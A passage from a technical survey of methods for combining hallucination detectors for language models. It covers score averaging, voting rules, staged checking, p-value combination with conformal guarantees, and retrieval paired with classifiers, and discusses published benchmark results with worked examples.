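Averaging raised AUROC by 2.4 points on both datasets. On HalOmi, taking the maximum lowered it by 8.1 points and the isolation forest lowered it by 12.5, losses several times larger than the gain from averaging. The false positive rates favour averaging less than they seem to, because another single detector, based on token probability, already had a rate of 28.9% on HalOmi.

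Taking the maximum worked poorly for the three internal detectors on HalOmi, whose AUROCs were 86.7, 82.3 and 64.8. The maximum scored 67.7, close to the weakest detector, while the average scored 89.9. The isolation forest may have done poorly because its reference set was small, as Himmi and colleagues suggest. They had 100,000 unlabelled examples for LfaN-Hall, but only a tenth of the dataset for HalOmi. A method that looks for anomalies is also poorly suited to data in which a third of the cases are hallucinations.

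Combining fewer detectors sometimes worked better. On LfaN-Hall, the best four had a false positive rate of 13.7%, compared with 17.1% for all six. On HalOmi, the best pair had a rate of 27.5%, compared with 28.9% for all seven. The researchers found these subsets by comparing results on the test data, so a user choosing detectors in advance should expect a smaller improvement.

Anyone reimplementing STARE should be careful with its printed formula. The text describes putting the scores on a common scale and averaging them. The formula instead multiplies each raw score by its own rescaled value:

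STARE(x) = Σ wₖ · sₖ(x), where wₖ = (sₖ(x) − minₖ) / (maxₖ − minₖ).

This does not remove differences in scale, since a detector with scores from 0 to 100 can still contribute a hundred times as much as one with scores from 0 to 1. It also fails to preserve the order of negative scores. If a detector's scores run from −10 (safe) to 0 (suspect), the product is 0 at both ends and −2.5 in the middle, so the safest and the most suspect translations get the same value. Summing only the wₖ matches the description. The published code would show which version produced the results.

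### Flagging on either verdict or on both

An operator can give each detector its own threshold and merge the verdicts instead of the scores. The "either" rule flags an answer if at least one detector does, and the "both" rule flags it only if both do.

Suppose detector A catches 70% of hallucinations, detector B catches 60%, and each falsely flags 10% of correct answers. Suppose also that their errors are independent, both among hallucinations and among correct answers. Both detectors miss 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of hallucinations, so a rule that flags an answer when either detector flags it catches 88%. Both pass 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of correct answers, so the same rule falsely flags 19%. A rule that requires both detectors to flag the answer catches 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of hallucinations and falsely flags 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of correct answers.

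Precision, the share of flags that are right, also depends on how common hallucinations are. If 50 of 1,000 answers (5%) are hallucinations, Detector A flags 35 of them and 95 of the 950 correct answers, so its precision is 35/130, or 27%.

| Rule | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision at a 5% hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 70% | 10% | 27% |
| B alone | 60% | 10% | 24% |
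| Either | 88% | 19% | 20% |
| Both | 42% | 1% | 69% |

Flagging a claim when either detector flags it makes sense when a missed hallucination could do serious harm and a reviewer has time for many false alarms. Requiring both detectors to flag it makes sense when each flag has serious consequences, for example because it accuses someone of an error.

Part of each change comes from moving the threshold, which an operator could do with A alone. In the normal-score model described earlier, A has a separation of 1.81 and B of 1.53. At 19% false alarms, A alone would catch 82% of hallucinations, so the "either" rule adds 6 points. At 1% false alarms, A alone would catch 30%, so the "both" rule adds 12. Averaging the two scores catches more than these rules do, with 93% caught at 19% false alarms and 51% at 1%, because the average uses how far each score is from its threshold, which the verdicts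 discard.

Errors that the detectors share affect the two rules differently. If A and B both miss 22% of hallucinations instead of 12%, "either" catches 78% instead of 88%, while "both" catches 52% instead of 42%, because the two rules' detection rates always add up to A's plus B's, here 130%. For "both", the danger is shared false alarms. If the detectors wrongly flag the same 5% of correct answers instead of the same 1%, and still jointly catch 42% of hallucinations, precision drops from 69% to 31%.

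Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured this trade-off on citations, where a hallucination is a reference with invented or wrong details. They looked up 1,119 references in the CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv databases and applied three rules to the same search results.

| Rule | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
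| Flag if fewer than half have it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Each database covers only part of the literature, so a real paper is often missing from at least one. The "any" rule, which flags a reference if any of the three databases lacks its title, therefore flags real references almost as often as false ones. An outage can have the same effect if the software treats a failed lookup as a missing paper. Flagging a reference only if all three lack the title removes most false alarms, but it misses references that give a real paper's title with the wrong authors or venue.

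Kim and colleagues recovered most of those cases by adding a different kind of evidence. Their checker, bibtex-updater, also flags a reference when a database record contradicts it. It caught 82.0% with a 5.1% false-alarm rate. They treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the checker alongside the benchmark. When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. At the 2% error rate they consider realistic for a conference, the most precise verifier developed independently of the benchmark had a precision of only about 16%.

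### Staged checking

Under the "both" rule, detector B needs to check only the answers that detector A flags, because B's result can't change the outcome for an answer A passes. This reduces computation without changing the final results or error rates.

With a cost of c₁ per answer for the first stage, c₂ for the second, and a share q of answers forwarded, the expected cost per answer is

cost = c₁ + q·c₂.

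A third stage adds q·q₂·c₃ to the cost per answer, where q₂ is the share of forwarded answers that the second stage forwards again. In the example, A flags 13% of all answers. If A costs 1 unit per answer and B costs 50, staging costs 1 + 0.13 × 50 = 7.5 units per answer, compared with 51 for running both every time. Staging the "either" rule saves little because B must check the 87% of answers that A passes, which brings the total to 44.5 units per answer.

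A false alarm at the first stage now triggers one extra check instead of reaching the user. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), which applies the idea to harmful video, notes that the first threshold can therefore be lowered as far as the computing budget allows. In the normal-score model, A catches 90% of hallucinations if its threshold allows 30% false alarms. If B then checks everything A flags, the two together catch 0.90 × 0.60 = 54% of hallucinations with 3% false alarms, for 17.5 units. Detection cannot exceed 60% at any first threshold, because B catches only 60% even when it checks every answer.

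Many systems use two thresholds at the first stage. They pass answers with low scores, flag those with high scores, and forward only the undecided ones in between. The misses then have two sources:

missed share = share passed at stage one + (share forwarded × share of those cleared at stage two).

Suppose that, of 100 hallucinations, the first stage flags 45, accepts 15 as correct and forwards 40 to the second stage, which catches 90% of them. The system then catches 45 + 36 = 81. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 85, since the other 15 never reach it.

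The first detector wrongly scores those 15 hallucinations as correct with high confidence. In the Noto example, a consistency check would pass "baseball", and the web search that could have corrected it would never run. Reducing the lower threshold doesn't help much when such errors score no higher than correct answers, because the system then has to forward nearly everything. An operator can estimate the loss by sending a random sample of passed answers to the second detector. Putting retrieval first avoids this gap, but then every answer needs a search.

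Staging worked well in Kim and colleagues' citation tests because the first stage, bibtex-updater, rarely passed an error with confidence. It caught 99.2% of the hallucinated references on which it reached a verdict. In the staged system, it settled 882 of the 1,119 references and forwarded the other 237 to a language model with search tools. When that model was GPT-5.1 and the system flagged any reference that neither stage could settle, it caught 97.4% of hallucinated references with 3.9% false alarms.

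Other arrangements of the same checker and model did worse. When the researchers put the checker's output into GPT-5.1's prompt for every reference, the model caught 84.3% with 14.4% false alarms. When the model could choose whether to call the checker, it caught 98.0% but with 47.0% false alarms. This false alarm rate depends heavily on the data, and was only 4.5% on a separate set of 341 references written by ChatGPT. The staged results, like the checker's own, benefit from the checker having been developed alongside the benchmark.

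A much weaker first stage can also save money. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) describes a check against a table of token ranks that takes about 2.6 microseconds per token. On FRANK, a set of annotated summaries, sending only 10% of cases to an expensive detector kept most of that detector's accuracy. The trade-off worsened rapidly when the system sent more cases to the expensive detector.

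The staged system in *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) starts with token entropy, which requires no extra computation once the model has written its answer. Liu reports that 57% of queries stop at that stage. Whether stopping there is safe depends on the task. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.724 on school arithmetic but only 0.52 on factual questions, where using it to choose which queries to forward would be little better than choosing at random. Liu did not compare the staged system directly with methods that merge all the scores.

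A system can instead choose a detector before running any. *HalluScan* predicts the risk of hallucination from features such as the topic, the length of the answer and the number of named entities. For high-risk answers, it selects semantic entropy if the budget allows and a different method if not. The risk predictor learned from the full results of the same benchmark, so its performance there would be weak evidence of how well it handles new kinds of question.

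### Combining p-values

Converting detector scores to p-values puts them on a common scale. A p-value is the probability that a correct answer would get a score at least as suspicious as the one observed. For example, a p-value of 0.02 means that 2% of correct answers would get a score at least this suspicious, whether the original score was an entropy or a judge's rating.

Reehorst and Schniter list several standard ways to merge p-values. Bonferroni's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of detectors, so it resembles the maximum rule. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values. Stouffer's method converts each p-value to a normal score, then divides the sum of the scores by the square root of their number. Simes's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of detectors, divides it by its rank, and takes the smallest result.

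Two cases with two detectors show how the methods differ. The entries are combined p-values, so smaller ones are stronger evidence of a hallucination.

| Method | One strong signal (0.02 and 0.40) | Two moderate signals (0.06 and 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Simes | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| Fisher | 0.047 | 0.024 |
| Stouffer | 0.051 | 0.014 |

Bonferroni suits detectors that each catch different hallucinations, while Fisher and Stouffer give stronger combined evidence when detectors agree. But the standard Fisher and Stouffer calculations assume that the detectors are independent on correct answers. If the second detector copies the first, two p-values of 0.06 contain no more evidence than one, and a Fisher test set to a 10% false-alarm rate flags 14% of correct answers.

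In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) use a rule that allows for any dependence between the scores. They use it to judge questions by how reliably the model answers them.

1. Build a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly. The researchers sampled 20 answers per question and accepted the question if at least 18 had enough words in common with the reference answer. The default set has 1,000 questions.
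2. Compute each detector's score for every calibration question and for the new question. The study used four scores, all based on comparing repeated answers.
3. Convert each new score to a conformal p-value, (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + size of the calibration set). If 19 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high, the p-value is 20/1,000 = 0.02.
4. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one in position j with the limit

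   limit(j) = (α / [(1 + ε) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)]) · (j/K),

   where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and ε is a safety margin for the limited size of the calibration set.
5. Flag the question if any p-value is at or below its limit.

The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K corrects for dependence between the scores. With four detectors it is 2.08, so for α = 0.10, ignoring the small margin ε, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. P-values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.30 and 0.60 lead to a flag because the second is below its limit of 0.024, even though the first is above its limit of 0.012. Without the correction, the limits would be about twice as high.

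With a chosen high probability over the draw of the calibration set, at most a share α of new correct cases will raise an alarm. This guarantee holds only if the calibration set is large enough and the new cases are exchangeable with it, meaning a new correct case is statistically like one more member of the set. A shift to another subject can break exchangeability. The limit also applies only to the average across questions, so false alarms may be frequent on one type of question and rare on another. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks claims about power grids, addresses this by computing conformal p-values separately for six types of claim.

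The guarantee limits the false-alarm rate but doesn't ensure that the method detects hallucinations. If all the scores miss a hallucination, its p-values look ordinary and the method doesn't flag it. This is likely whenever the model repeats the same mistake, because all four scores in the study compare repeated answers.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested four models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. The table shows the share of hallucination-prone questions detected at a 10% false-alarm rate.

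| Dataset and model | Worst single score | Best single score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama 2 13B | 56.7% | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| CoQA, Mistral 7B | 40.0% | 61.1% | 57.2% |
| CoQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| CoQA, DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 54.5% | 72.8% | 68.3% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 45.0% | 84.8% | 81.7% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
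| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 45.2% | 90.4% | 90.9% |

The combination caught the most in three of the eight cases. It had the highest AUROC in six, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. It mainly protects against choosing the wrong score. Lexical similarity, which measures shared wording between the sampled answers, was the best single score for two models on CoQA but the worst for every model on TriviaQA. On two sets of arithmetic problems, lexical similarity caught nothing at this false-alarm rate, while the combination caught 86% to 93%. The best single score caught more each time, 92% to 97%.

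These detection rates do not test the guarantee, because the researchers tuned the multiplier in front of j/K until the false-alarm rate met the 10% target. They acknowledge that 1,000 calibration questions are too few for a strong guarantee. Detection rates were similar with 5,000 questions, a number they chose to meet the theoretical requirement. Operators may find it hard to collect thousands of questions with known answers, especially since these have to resemble the questions users will ask.

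## Retrieved evidence with learned classifiers

Outside evidence can contradict an error that the model repeats every time, whereas detectors that compare repeated answers miss such errors even when their scores are combined. Alansari and Luqman list retrieval with learned classifiers among the combinations they consider promising. That description fits two different arrangements, only one of which combines detectors.

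### Series and parallel arrangements

In a series arrangement, a search fetches passages and a trained classifier predicts whether they support the claim. The two parts form a single detector. The entailment classifiers described earlier work this way, as do the trained verifiers in Su and colleagues' comparison. If the search for Masahito Noto returns a page about a baseball player with a similar name, the classifier will probably label "baseball" as supported.

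Only the parallel arrangement is an ensemble, in which an evidence checker and a classifier without access to the evidence produce separate verdicts. The second classifier could be a probe on the activations of the model that wrote the answer. A failed search doesn't affect the probe, which may still flag "baseball".

The accuracy of a series arrangement is

accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·b,

where r is the chance that the search finds relevant evidence (not the correlation from earlier sections), a is the classifier's accuracy when it does, and b is its accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose r = 0.80, a = 0.90 and b = 0.55. Accuracy is then 0.72 + 0.11 = 0.83. Even a classifier that never erred when it had the evidence would reach only 0.91.

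The value of b depends on how the classifier labels claims for which it has no evidence. If it labels them all unsupported, b is the share of them that are false. If that share is 20%, overall accuracy drops to 0.76, and 16% of all claims are true but wrongly flagged because the search couldn't confirm them.

A parallel classifier can handle the claims that lack evidence. If its accuracy on them is c, it adds (1 − r)·(c − b) to the overall accuracy.

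| Change to the example | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83 |
| Better classifier (a = 0.95) | 0.87 |
| Better search (r = 0.90) | 0.865 |
| Parallel classifier for claims without evidence (c = 0.75) | 0.87 |

The last row assumes that the system recognises when the search has failed and that the parallel classifier does well on the claims for which it failed. Those claims may be hard for the classifier too, since a fact that few web pages mention is probably also rare in the model's training data.

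### HALT-RAG: several classifiers reading one source

*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) combines two entailment classifiers with simple word statistics. It is designed for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that a search has fetched. HALT-RAG takes the source text and the answer as input and does no searching itself.

1. It cuts both texts into windows of 320 tokens without overlap and pairs each source window with each answer window.
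2. Two ready-made entailment classifiers, one from the RoBERTa family and one from the DeBERTa family, score every pair. Goswami and Kurra do not train them further.
3. It keeps the maximum and the mean of each score. If one answer window gets contradiction scores of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.10 against three source windows, the maximum is 0.90 and the mean 0.35.
4. It adds the lengths of the texts, the ratio of those lengths, and two measures of how many words they share.
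5. A second-level classifier turns all these features into one score. Goswami and Kurra use logistic regression for summaries and dialogue, and a linear support vector classifier for question answering.
6. A calibration step converts the score into a probability, and the system flags answers above a threshold. The threshold is the one with the highest F1 among those that keep precision at 0.70 or more.

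The calibration step needs scores for examples that the second-level classifier was not trained on, because classifiers tend to be overconfident on their training data. Goswami and Kurra therefore split the labelled examples into five parts, train the classifier on four, and score the fifth. They repeat this until every example has an out-of-fold score, meaning a score from a classifier that was not trained on it.

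Out-of-fold scores matter even more when the first-level detectors are trained on the same examples as the second level, which otherwise learns to give their scores too much weight. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) tested this with a second-level classifier that combines signals from a model's hidden layers. With Mistral 7B, training without out-of-fold scores lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.984 to 0.887 on HaluEval, a benchmark of generated and human-annotated hallucinations, and from 0.983 to 0.874 on trivia.

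HALT-RAG's results on HaluEval vary widely by task. Recall is the share of hallucinations caught.

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.979 | 0.005 |
| Summarisation | 0.712 | 0.851 | 0.776 | 0.011 |
| Dialogue | 0.706 | 0.776 | 0.739 | 0.013 |

Precision on summaries and dialogue is barely above the required 0.70, so nearly three in ten flags are wrong. When the system abstained on roughly the least certain tenth of cases, precision rose to 0.798 for summaries and 0.783 for dialogue, although F1 for dialogue fell slightly, to 0.724. Goswami and Kurra attribute the high question-answering score to short, self-contained answers, and the weaker dialogue result to the fixed windows, since the meaning of a reply can depend on something said much earlier.

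They tested the system with parts removed only on summarisation, where the full version had an F1 of 0.768 on the development data. With DeBERTa as the only entailment classifier, alongside the word statistics, F1 was 0.750, so the second classifier added 0.018. The word statistics, which take almost no compute, added 0.013. Removing the entailment scores lowered F1 the most, to 0.723. Without a similar test on question answering, it is unclear how much of the 0.979 depends on entailment and how much on simpler features such as answer length.

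The reported calibration errors are probably too low, because Goswami and Kurra seem to have fitted the calibration step and the thresholds on the same predictions they scored. HaluEval supplies a clean, relevant source for every example, so r is 1 in the formula above and the results estimate only a. Goswami and Kurra acknowledge that they did not test noisy or irrelevant retrieved text, which both entailment classifiers would receive.

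### Combining classifiers compared with training a better one

In *SIRIN*, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) compared probes and judges on RAGTruth, the human-labelled set of answers described earlier. They did not have the activations of the models that wrote the answers, so they ran each passage, question and answer through Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and applied their probes to its activations. They fine-tuned some judges on labelled examples and only prompted others. The table gives AUROC.

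| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Data to prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe using decision trees | 0.879 | 0.765 | 0.853 |
| The same probe with attention features (ensemble) | 0.880 | 0.777 | 0.849 |
| Probe that learns which tokens to weight | 0.869 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.816 | 0.630 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |
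| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |

The probe ensemble added features that measure how much the model attends to the passage and how much to its own earlier words. Adding these attention features changed AUROC by −0.004 to +0.012. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension set, the ensemble did worse than the decision-tree probe alone (0.740 against 0.784). The ensemble's other features come from the same model reading the same text, which may be why the attention features added so little.

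Fine-tuning Qwen3 4B as a judge raised its AUROC by 0.144 to 0.276 compared with prompting it, and the fine-tuned judge performed best on all three tasks. An operator with enough labelled examples would have gained far more by training this judge than by adding features to a probe. Parchiev and colleagues caution that detectors may need recalibration outside the domain of their training data. They do not report combining the judge with a probe, so it is unknown whether the probe would correct any of the judge's errors.

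Uncertainty scores were tested only on SQuAD 2.0, where Qwen3 4B had written the answers. Other models wrote the RAGTruth answers, and Qwen3 4B's token probabilities would have been a poor measure of those models' uncertainty. The best single uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.674, the best three combined reached 0.690, and the fine-tuned judge reached 0.870.

Adding a weak signal can also make a detector worse. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a detector that uses 33 features and needs no access to the model's internals. Its AUROC was 0.770 to 0.833, while classifiers trained on hidden states scored only 0.543 to 0.637. Feeding both kinds of input to one classifier gave 0.748 to 0.793, lower than the 33 features alone. The paper attributes the drop to noise in the hidden states, which the classifier had many opportunities to fit because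 it received 16,384 hidden-state values. Those values came from four evenly spaced layers, so better-chosen layers might have given a different result.

*Grounding Probes* found a clear gain from combining a different pair of detectors, LettuceDetect and the observer-model probe described earlier. Both take the same passage and answer as input. LettuceDetect reads them as text and marks unsupported words. On RAGTruth, LettuceDetect scored 0.864, the probe 0.894, and a weighted average of the two 0.924. Equal weights gave nearly the same result, so the gain doesn't depend on tuning the weights. The average also beat both detectors on the answers of each of the six models in the dataset.

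The probe was much better on summaries (0.838 against 0.746), while LettuceDetect was slightly better on data-to-prose outputs (0.897 against 0.880). In the normal-score model used earlier, an average of 0.924 implies that the two detectors' scores correlate at about 0.34 within each class. This estimate is rough because it assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread.

The researchers also tried a staged version, in which the probe's score replaced LettuceDetect's only on uncertain cases. It improved AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029 over LettuceDetect, less than half the 0.060 gain from averaging. The best achievable F1 fell by 0.026 to 0.042 because no single threshold suited the two detectors' mixed scores.

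A strong single classifier may still be better than this pair. Averaged over the three RAGTruth tasks, the combination in *Grounding Probes* scored 0.901, and Parchiev and colleagues' fine-tuned judge scored 0.929. The comparison is loose because the figures come from separate studies. In both studies, every detector reads the supplied passage, so an irrelevant passage could mislead all of them.

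### Scientist QA: how well evidence checking works with perfect evidence

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares evidence checking against probes and uncertainty scores on the same answers. Its benchmark, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions. Each gives a description that broadly fits two similar scientists, adds a fact that rules one out, and asks which scientist it describes. In one example, the model must decide whether a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein.

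Models often choose the wrong scientist even when they can correctly answer questions about the deciding facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, chose wrongly on 23.9% of the questions. In 61% of those cases, it correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, its error rate fell to 0.2%.

The researchers tested detection on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence checker was MiniCheck, a classifier trained to decide whether a document supports a claim, so this is a series arrangement. The simple form scores how well the profiles support the chosen scientist. The contrastive form also scores the rejected scientist and subtracts that score.

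A later study by Tong and colleagues, which shares several authors with the earlier one, repeats these figures and adds three benchmarks. It also tests a new detector that removes the most influential words from the question and measures how the model's preference between two answers changes. A trained classifier turns those changes and hidden states into a score without using any outside evidence. The table gives AUROC.

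| Detector | Scientist QA, all | Scientist QA, facts known | Trivia | Arithmetic | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, simple | 0.809 | 0.717 | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.604 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | 0.987 | 0.926 | 0.823 | 0.506 | 0.526 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.646 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.826 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.657 | 0.671 | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.869 |
| SelfCheckGPT (consistency) | 0.580 | 0.593 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
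| Semantic entropy | 0.528 | 0.518 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
| Word removal | 0.794 | 0.910 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |

On the full Scientist QA set, MiniCheck scored 0.81 to 0.99, while all the probes and uncertainty scores that Hu and colleagues tested scored below 0.66. But Hu and colleagues supplied the profiles, so the test did not involve finding the right page or handling a missing one. They warn against treating this as a direct comparison with detectors that have no evidence.

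The contrastive form also has the advantage that each question names the only possible alternative, unlike an open question such as "What sport does Masahito Noto play?" On questions about facts Llama had demonstrably learned, the simple form scored 0.717, slightly below the hidden-state probe's 0.730.

How the data is split can change this ranking. Tong and colleagues kept all questions about the same person in one fold, so that a probe could not learn facts about people in the test set. When they split the questions at random instead, the hidden-state probe's score on the known-facts questions rose from 0.730 to 0.904, close to contrastive MiniCheck's 0.926.

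### Matching detectors to the causes of errors

Tong and colleagues assigned each error one of the four causes described earlier. They first tested whether the model could supply the required fact, or do the required calculation, outside the original question. They classified the error as wrong knowledge if the model consistently preferred the wrong fact, and as missing knowledge if its answers were ambiguous. If the model passed, they looked at six new answers to the original question. They attributed the error to a distraction in the question if five or six were wrong, and to unstable reasoning if two to four were wrong.

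Their figures don't neatly fit the idea that wrong knowledge calls for outside evidence. Wrong knowledge caused 47.6% of the errors on trivia and only 5.4% on the full Scientist QA set, but contrastive MiniCheck scored 0.987 on Scientist QA and 0.823 on trivia, where two probes scored higher. The quality of the evidence may have mattered more than the cause of the error. The error categories are also approximate, since the researchers used different tests and cut-offs for different benchmarks.

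Sorting errors by cause also suggests that detectors suited to different causes should complement each other, but the evidence is mixed. On arithmetic, combining word removal with SelfCheckGPT gave an AUROC of 0.821, compared with about 0.76 and 0.783 separately. On Scientist QA, the same kind of combination brought no gain. On trivia with the model Qwen2.5 7B, adding hidden-state features to word removal lowered AUROC from 0.902 to 0.866. None of these tests included MiniCheck. Combining it with word removal would have directly tested the use of retrieved evidence alongside a classifier that doesn't see it.

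### Recognising when the evidence is missing

A parallel classifier is most useful when the search has failed, so the system needs to detect failed searches. Parchiev and colleagues treat this as a separate task. Before the model answers, a detector reads the question and the retrieved text and estimates whether the text is sufficient. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that its passages can't answer, the fine-tuned Qwen3 4B judge had an AUROC of 0.957 on this task, while the uncertainty scores had AUROCs of only 0.520 to 0.588.

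They then tested this check on notes retrieved by SimpleMem, a system that stores notes from a user's past conversations and searches them to answer new questions. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the retrieved notes were sufficient, whether the finished answer was faithful to them, or both. The system withheld answers that failed.

| Check | Accuracy of the answers given | Questions left unanswered |
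|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 0% |
| Sufficient evidence | 72.5% | 21.2% |
| Faithful answer | 68.8% | 20.0% |
| Both | 79.3% | 35.9% |

Out of 100 questions, the system without checks gives about 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones. With both checks, it gives about 51 right and 13 wrong, which is 25 fewer wrong answers but also 11 fewer right ones. Both checks also improved accuracy on two other memory systems, from 37.8% to 51.0% and from 50.2% to 64.5%. But using both leaves more questions unanswered than using either one alone, so the test doesn't show whether one check with a stricter threshold would have done as well.

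### CHECK: a parallel design with little direct testing

Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, describe CHECK, a parallel system for medical answers. A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each answer with a database of clinical-trial summaries. It checks separately whether the database supports the answer and whether the database contradicts it. If the database does neither, the judge reports a coverage gap.

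A second classifier uses the probabilities that several language models assign to the words of the answer, without using the database. It treats high uncertainty or disagreement among the models as signs of hallucination. CHECK then merges the verdicts.

| Database judge | Classifier | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Fact | Accept the answer |
| Hallucination | Hallucination | Flag the answer |
| Hallucination | Fact | Ask a human; the models may have learned a false fact |
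| Fact | Hallucination | Ask a human; the reasoning may be faulty |
| Coverage gap | Either | Use the classifier's verdict and ask a human to confirm it |

Sending disagreements to human reviewers can create a lot of work. The two independent detectors from the earlier example catch 70% and 60% of hallucinations, and each falsely flags 10% of correct answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations, the detectors will disagree on 194 answers, of which only 23 are hallucinations. Both will pass another 6 hallucinations, which no one will review.

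Coverage gaps made up 29% of the answering model's answers when it saw only a trial's title, 16% when it saw the raw trial record, and 2% when it saw a curated summary. If we use these shares as 1 − r and assume, as in the example above, that the classifier is 20 points more accurate than the judge on such answers, the classifier would add 5.8, 3.2 and 0.4 points of accuracy. A parallel classifier therefore adds much less accuracy when the evidence covers nearly everything.

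The researchers tested the classifier on coverage gaps by reviewing the ten answers it rated most suspect and the ten it rated least suspect. It was right on 19 of the 20. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. The researchers did not review answers with middling scores, where the classifier is most likely to be wrong.

The classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 on the clinical-trial answers, but its training labels came from the database judge, so it may have learned some of the judge's mistakes. Most of the factual training examples came from answers written with a summary, and many of the hallucinated ones came from answers written with only a title, so the classifier could also have partly learned to tell well-informed answers from poorly informed ones. Its AUROC of 0.96 on a separate set of questions about medical disorders suggests that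 it learned more than that, although the hallucinations in that set were synthetic.

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues also report that CHECK reduced hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%. The first rate is for answers written from a title and the second is for answers written from a curated summary, so the difference measures the benefit of giving the model better information, not the benefit of combining detectors. The judge also checked the answers against the same summaries the model used to write them.

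### Tests of each part alone and together

The most direct test of this pairing would score the same answers with an evidence checker alone, with a classifier that never sees the evidence, and with both. CHECK's design allows this comparison, but its main results do not include it. FAVA and HaluAgent also use retrieval and trained models, but in series. FAVA is a fine-tuned model that reads retrieved passages. Alansari and Luqman describe HaluAgent as a small fine-tuned model that can call a web search, a calculator and a code interpreter.

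Published tests of all three conditions seem to be rare. *Grounding Probes* comes closest because it scores two detectors separately and together, but both read the supplied passage. Its probes trained on labelled answers with their passages had an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894, compared with 0.642 to 0.723 for probes trained on question-answering data without passages. The two sets of probes also differed in training labels, the layers they read and numerical precision, so the passages account for an unknown part of the gap.

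The main support for adding an evidence-free classifier to retrieval is therefore the argument that a failed search doesn't affect the classifier, together with CHECK's 20 reviewed answers.

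## Retrieved evidence with the model's own uncertainty

A failed search doesn't affect the answering model's token probabilities or repeated answers, so these signals could compensate for missing evidence, as a probe could. UniFact, the framework in which Su and colleagues compared the detector pairs, tests this by scoring 17 detectors and five combinations on the same answers.

### How UniFact puts both kinds of detector on the same answers

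Researchers developed evidence checking and model-based detection on separate benchmarks, each suited to only one approach. FEVER, a standard fact-checking benchmark, supplies labeled claims but no record of a model generating them, so a detector has no token probabilities to read and no model to sample again. Other benchmarks store the outputs of particular language models, so they can't be used to test a detector on a newer model.

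UniFact stores questions, reference answers and reference passages, and produces everything else live:

1. The model under test answers a question. The framework records its internal signals and, for detectors that need them, samples five more answers.
2. A judge, Qwen2.5 32B, compares the answer with the reference material and labels it accurate or hallucinated. Four students who checked 1,602 labels agreed with 97.4% of the "hallucinated" ones and 99.0% of the others.
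3. Each detector scores the answer. The evidence-based verifiers don't see the reference material. They search 21 million Wikipedia passages and read the top three.

Su and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on six sets of 500 questions. Three sets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA) contain questions about single facts. The other three require the model to combine facts, either by following a chain from one to the next ("bridge" questions) or by comparing two things.

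Thirteen internal detectors use signals from the model that wrote the answer. They include token probability and entropy, several consistency scores, P(True), and two classifiers that read activations, SAPLMA and MIND. The four verifiers, LLM-Q, LLM-QA, BERT-Q and BERT-QA, use retrieved evidence. In their names, LLM means that a prompted Qwen2.5 32B reads the evidence, and BERT means that a small trained BERT classifier does. Q means that the search used only the question, and QA means that it used both the question and the answer.

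Some details of the set-up could favour particular detectors. Qwen2.5 32B serves as both judge and verifier, and the BERT classifiers were trained on that judge's labels for other questions. The main text describes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, but the appendix gives a sampling temperature of 0.8. If the appendix is right, some errors come from randomly sampling unlikely tokens, and token uncertainty detects these easily.

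Eight different detectors ranked first at least once across the 12 tests (six question sets, each run with two models). An internal detector ranked first in seven tests and a verifier in the other five.

### How often the two kinds correct each other

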